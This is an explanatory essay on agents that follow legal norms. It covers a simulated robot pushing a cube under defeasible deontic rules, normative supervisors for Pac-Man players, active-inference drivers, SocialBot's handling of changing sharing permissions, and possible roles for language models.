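People wrote the flat's equations and its rules by hand. In September 2026, Waldner and colleagues used a learned world model instead of written equations and connected it to rules in defeasible deontic logic. Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid. The simulator records the cube's true position, so they could measure how often the rules received false facts.

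### One push

The grid has nine cells, numbered 0 to 8, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube is 9 centimetres wide and starts in one of the eight outer cells. It has to reach the cell directly opposite, so the straight route always crosses the centre, cell 4, which the rules normally forbid. The planner receives a camera image and the position of the robot's arm, and has to infer the cube's position from the image.

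Suppose the cube is in cell 1 and its goal is in cell 7, on the far side of the centre. An agent that obeys the rules chooses a push as follows:

1. The world model converts the image into a list of numbers, its internal description of the scene.
2. The planner proposes a push, and the world model predicts the numbers that would follow from it.
3. Two probes, which are programs trained to read particular facts from those numbers, estimate the cube's position and the colour of a sign next to the grid.
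4. The estimates become facts, such as "the cube is in cell 4", and the rules give a verdict on them. Here the push is forbidden.
5. The planner drops that branch and tries others, looking up to three pushes ahead.

The robot carries out only the first push of the plan it selects, then takes a new image and starts again. Each legal decision takes 16.6 milliseconds, while planning takes 12.5 seconds per push.

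The fourth step relies on a counts-as rule. The position probe produces two coordinates, and somebody had to specify which coordinates count as being in cell 4. Such a rule is much easier to write for a square on a table than for exclusion from a flat.

### The law of the grid

These are the main rules:

- The cube must not enter the centre, and if it does, it must leave.
- When the sign is yellow, the cube must go to a yellow cell and check in.
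- Checking in turns the sign green, or red if the cube has already been through the centre.
- A green sign permits the cube to enter the centre, and this permission overrides the ban.
- When the sign is red, the cube must stop moving.

The rule about red signs makes the robot stop indirectly. A red sign creates a duty to be in the centre, which conflicts with the ban on being there, and neither outranks the other. In this version of the logic, being in the centre and staying out of it then both count as permitted, and a further rule turns that pair of permissions into a duty to stop. The leaking boiler produced a similar deadlock, but here the people who wrote the rules decided in advance how the robot should respond. Stopping is safe for a cube, but doing nothing about a gas leak would be dangerous.

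### Ignoring, obeying or pricing the law

Waldner and colleagues compared three agents with the same planner and world model:

- The "realistic" agent ignores the rules and picks the plan that ends nearest the goal.
- The "social" agent drops every push that it predicts will break the law.
- The "deviant" agent considers those pushes too, but for each one it adds 6.7 centimetres, half the width of a cell, to the plan's final distance from the goal.

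Each agent made 400 runs, 50 from each starting cell. A run was lawful if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell, and successful if the cube's centre reached the goal cell. The social agent was lawful in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It was successful in 66.2% of its runs, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant agent.

The deviant agent resembles the landlord who compares a likely fine with the extra rent. It enters the centre whenever it expects this to bring the cube more than 6.7 centimetres closer to the goal. It obeyed the ban on entering in 44.8% of its runs. A higher penalty would presumably have deterred it more often, so this figure depends on the penalty the researchers chose.

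Waldner and colleagues trace the social agent's failures to its own breaches rather than to the greater length of lawful routes. A cube that has been through the centre gets a red sign when it checks in, and the social agent then stops for good. It stood still at all 1,311 steps where it had a duty to, while the realistic agent never did. Most of the social agent's failures therefore seem to occur because it breaks a rule by accident and then strictly obeys the duty to stop.

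The social agent also responded to permission. When it could move the cube to the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions while the centre was forbidden and in 53.5% when a green sign permitted the move. The realistic agent's rate fell from 72.7% without permission to 35.6% with it, perhaps because the cube tended to be in different places when the sign was green. The cube's position is therefore unlikely to explain the social agent's increase.

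In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule in the middle of each run. The sign turned white, and the cube had to return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of these it had entered with permission. The change withdrew that permission without notice, so the cube was immediately in breach, whereas a legislature would often give people time to adjust. The cube left the centre, as it was now required to, by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs, and it eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400.

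### From the world to the facts

Waldner and colleagues call the loss of compliance caused by false facts the "grounding isomorphism gap". In this field, isomorphism means a close match between a legal text and its formal version. To measure the gap, they gave the social agent's planner and rules the true positions from the simulator. Compliance rose from 64.7% to 93%, so errors in prediction and perception had lowered it by 28.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining breaches to limits of the simulated environment, not to the rules.

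The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average. One error in ten exceeded 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred exceeded 19, which is more than the width of a cell. A cube in the middle of a cell has about 2.2 centimetres to spare on each side, so even an average error can make the planner miss a breach.

These figures combine two kinds of mistake. The world model may have wrongly predicted the result of the push, which is a causal error, or the probe may have misread a correct prediction. The experiment doesn't separate the two, although testing the probe on images taken after each push would help.

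The duty to leave the centre depends on where the cube already is, so it shows that misreading the cube's position matters by itself. The social agent received this duty 129 times, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not in the centre. Waldner and colleagues attribute these errors to the probe. The agent then had to abandon its route to repair a breach that had never happened, and the compliance score does not count this detour. A building manager's software could make the same mistake if it misread a door sensor and sent a locksmith to let in a tenant who was already home.

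When the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger than it was, the social agent's compliance rose a lot, to 88.7%, and it reached the goal more often. But this margin is too small for an error of 19 centimetres, and the grid has little room for a bigger one, since the cube and a 4-centimetre margin on one side take up 13 of a cell's 13.3 centimetres. The researchers suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin that covers a chosen share of cases.

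The same approach would work for a rule that the temperature in the flat must not fall below 18 degrees. If temperature forecasts are often wrong by two degrees, the software could aim for 20. This would use more fuel, and somebody would have to decide how much extra fuel a lower risk of breaking the rule is worth.

*Regulation-Aware Legal Digital Twins* also proposes connecting a learned world model to legal knowledge, in this case to answer questions about commercial contracts, such as whether a different course of action would have breached one. It identifies the same step, translating a model's internal states into legally relevant facts, as a key bottleneck.

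### From the verdict to the constraint

Even with perfect facts, "the cube must not be in cell 4" does not specify exactly what a planner must avoid. The rule could apply to the cube's centre or to any part of it, and only when the cube is at rest or throughout its path. Waldner and colleagues call this the "ontological isomorphism gap", because one legal conclusion has several faithful translations into a physical constraint.

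They scored the same runs under four readings of the ban. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied.

| What must stay out of cell 4 | Realistic | Social | Deviant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cube's centre, at rest | 35.2 | 97.8 | 68.0 |
| The cube's centre, along the whole path | 13.8 | 94.8 | 55.7 |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0 | 83.3 | 49.7 |
| Any part of the cube, along the whole path | 11.3 | 65.5 | 44.8 |

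The social agent's compliance score varies by 32.3 points depending on the reading, although its behaviour is identical in every row. The three agents rank in the same order under every reading, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. The researchers did not rerun the agents with each reading built into the planner, which would probably have changed the routes as well as the scores.

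In 17.8% of the social agent's runs, the cube touched the centre only while moving between two resting positions. The planner's images show the cube only at rest, so the planner could not have detected these breaches from them.

This problem differs from the vagueness of a word like "vehicle", because the ban on cell 4 looks clear and its author might never think to specify whether a corner of the cube counts. Similarly, "The flat must not fall below 18 degrees" does not specify which room to measure, or whether a brief drop at night is a breach. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the method of measurement its authors had in mind, so that others can inspect the choice.

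The percentages may not carry over to other robots. The experiment used a single cube that could not rotate, on nine cells in a simulator. People wrote all the rules and chose their vocabulary, and no language model took part.

### Supervisors for a game-playing program

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues had already used defeasible deontic logic to restrain reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Their 2021 paper, *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied it to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player earns points by eating pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" lets the player eat ghosts for extra points for a while. The researchers added a rule against eating ghosts.

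Their supervisor converted the state of the game into facts. Under one of its counts-as rules, moving north counted as eating a ghost if a vulnerable ghost was within reach in that direction. The supervisor removed the forbidden moves and let the trained player choose among the rest. If every move was forbidden, it looked for the one that violated the fewest norms relative to those it complied with. In batches of 100 games, a player trained to hunt ghosts ate 1.7 per game without the supervisor. With the supervisor, it ate none, and its win rate rose from 87% to 92%.

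The facts came directly from the game, so the closest comparison is with the robot that knew the cube's true position. But knowing the present state was not always enough. In a version that protected only the blue ghost, the player occasionally ate a power pellet and the ghost in the same move. The rule did not apply because the ghost was not yet vulnerable when the supervisor checked the move. A supervisor that applied the rule to a predicted state, as the robot planner does, could have caught this. The researchers instead added a rule that kept the player away from four risky places in the maze.

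Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also used the supervisor during training, to penalise forbidden moves. These are the results for a small maze with one ghost:

| Use of the supervisor | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Removing forbidden moves during play | 46.6% | 0.000 |
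| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Removing forbidden moves stopped the player from breaking the rule but made it much worse at the game. Neufeld compares this player to a driver who discovers only at the boundary that a road is private and has to turn back. A player trained with penalties can choose a lawful route from the start, but it still breaks the rule sometimes.

One of Neufeld's methods first selected the moves with the best expected compliance, then picked the highest-scoring move among them. Unlike the deviant agent, it did not weigh penalties against score, so the size of the penalty did not affect which moves it preferred.

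The method had trouble with duties that arise from a breach. If the rules required one action and, failing that, a second, the agent received the same penalty for taking only the second action as for taking neither, so it had no incentive to learn the second action.

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives each norm its own penalty. In one of the paper's games, the player had to eat a ghost early on, although another norm forbade eating ghosts, and had to pause for a turn after each ghost it ate. The best player failed to pause 0.003 times per game, compared with about 3.4 times for players trained without norms.

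They also argue against always putting the most important norm first. If avoiding collisions had absolute priority, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, because every journey carries some risk. They therefore search for penalties that allow slightly more breaches of a high-priority norm if this greatly reduces breaches of a lower-priority one. This trade-off makes sense for collisions, which no driver can rule out, but it is harder to justify for lockouts, since a landlord can always avoid changing the locks.

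Their method needs to know which facts hold in each state of the game. They call this a strong assumption for many real problems and suggest that software that detects objects in images could supply the facts. The robot experiment shows how much less an agent may comply with the rules because of that step.

### Law as a change of preference

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) proposes an agent that follows the law without a separate set of rules. In active inference, a theory from the life sciences, an agent has probabilistic beliefs about the hidden state of the world and acts to bring about the observations it prefers. The proposed agent's preferences depend on the legal context.

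The example is a simulated car whose goal is to move into the right-hand lane. It should stay in its lane if the line is solid and may cross if the line is dashed. If there is a siren, it should make way for the emergency vehicle, even if that means crossing a solid line, although other drivers will then honk. In the simulations, the car waited behind a solid line, crossed a dashed one, and crossed the solid line when a siren sounded.

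This design represents uncertainty about the facts. The car initially assigns a 12.5% probability to an emergency and updates it when it detects a siren, whereas the robot's position probe gives a single estimate with no measure of confidence. The car's confidence in its choice also rose once a siren had established which context applied.

The car stays behind a solid line only because its planner counts honking as a bad outcome. On an empty road at night, it would have no reason to wait. The rule about solid lines therefore enters the model as a forecast of other people's reactions, much as the law does for Holmes's bad man. The siren raises the value of being in the right-hand lane enough to outweigh the honking, but it does not add a duty that overrides the rule.

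The researchers set the strength of each preference by hand to illustrate the idea, so the results show that such a model can behave lawfully but don't show that it would learn to. They suggest that an agent could learn its preferences from how often people do things. It might then learn to prefer what drivers usually do, which is sometimes illegal.

### Norms that people keep changing

Waldner and colleagues specified by hand which rules override which. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, have a program work this out from the order and scope of what a person tells it. Their program, SocialBot, answers questions about people's likes and dislikes, and each person can tell it what it may share. By default it shares nothing. When instructions conflict, it follows these principles:

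- A later permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers the same ground or more.
- A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission did.
- A prohibition narrower than a permission makes an exception to it, whichever came first.
- If the two only partly overlap, the prohibition wins where they do.

For example, Plato tells SocialBot not to tell Socrates his drink preferences, then says that it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot declines to answer. The two rules partly overlap, because the prohibition covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates, while the permission covers only juice but applies to everybody.

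SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 artificial conversations the researchers tested. The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, so the perfect score is good evidence that the program follows its own principles, but weaker evidence that those principles match what people mean. For example, Plato may well have intended his second instruction to include Socrates.

SocialBot checks whether an action is permissible before carrying out a plan that includes it, but it treats obligations as permissions. If a landlord told it "You must keep the heating on", it would treat keeping the heating on as allowed but not required. The robot planner handles some duties better, since a yellow sign makes the yellow cell its new goal. SocialBot also works with only one person's norms at a time, so it could not settle a dispute between a landlord and a tenant.

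### Where a language model could fit

The most obvious use for a language model that also accepts images is to establish the facts. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using such models in simulated tasks. In one, the model chose the actions. In the other, it answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot was holding a bowl, and a conventional planner used the answers to choose the actions. The second method solved 46% of tasks with coloured blocks, compared with 9% for the first. In household tasks it solved only 5%, compared with 34%, partly because the robot could not see everything and mistakes about facts accumulated.

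A model that picks actions directly might therefore be more useful around the house. But it would not produce a list of facts to which a separate program could apply legal rules, and if it broke a rule, it would be harder to find out why.

*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) reduces one source of error by having the model first list the objects in a scene and then describe relations only between those objects. Planning from these descriptions worked better than having the model plan directly. However, an object missing from the list can't appear in any relation, so if the model overlooked the tenant, no rule about excluding him would apply.

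A language model could also replace the world model and predict what each action will do, but this would add causal errors like those in the tests of physical planning. A world model trained on pushes seems safer for predicting how a cube on a table will move, while a language model may be more useful for predicting how a tenant will react to a rent rise.

Translating the law into rules is a more promising job, because a lawyer can check the result before the robot moves. The main risk is leaving rules out, since the models that Horner and colleagues tested missed many of the experts' rules. Unlike a misread image, which may affect only one push, a missing rule could affect every later decision.

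A language model could also list the possible readings of a rule, such as whether a corner of the cube counts, before an engineer builds one into the planner. None of these experiments tested this. If the model instead applied one reading without mentioning the others, that choice would be as hard to notice as the engineer's.

There is little reason to let a language model give the verdict. Once the facts and rules are in place, the existing program applies them in milliseconds and always gives the same answer to the same question. It also records which rule and which facts led to each verdict. Waldner and colleagues found the 68 false repair duties by comparing that record with the cube's true positions. The record would not have helped them find a missing rule.
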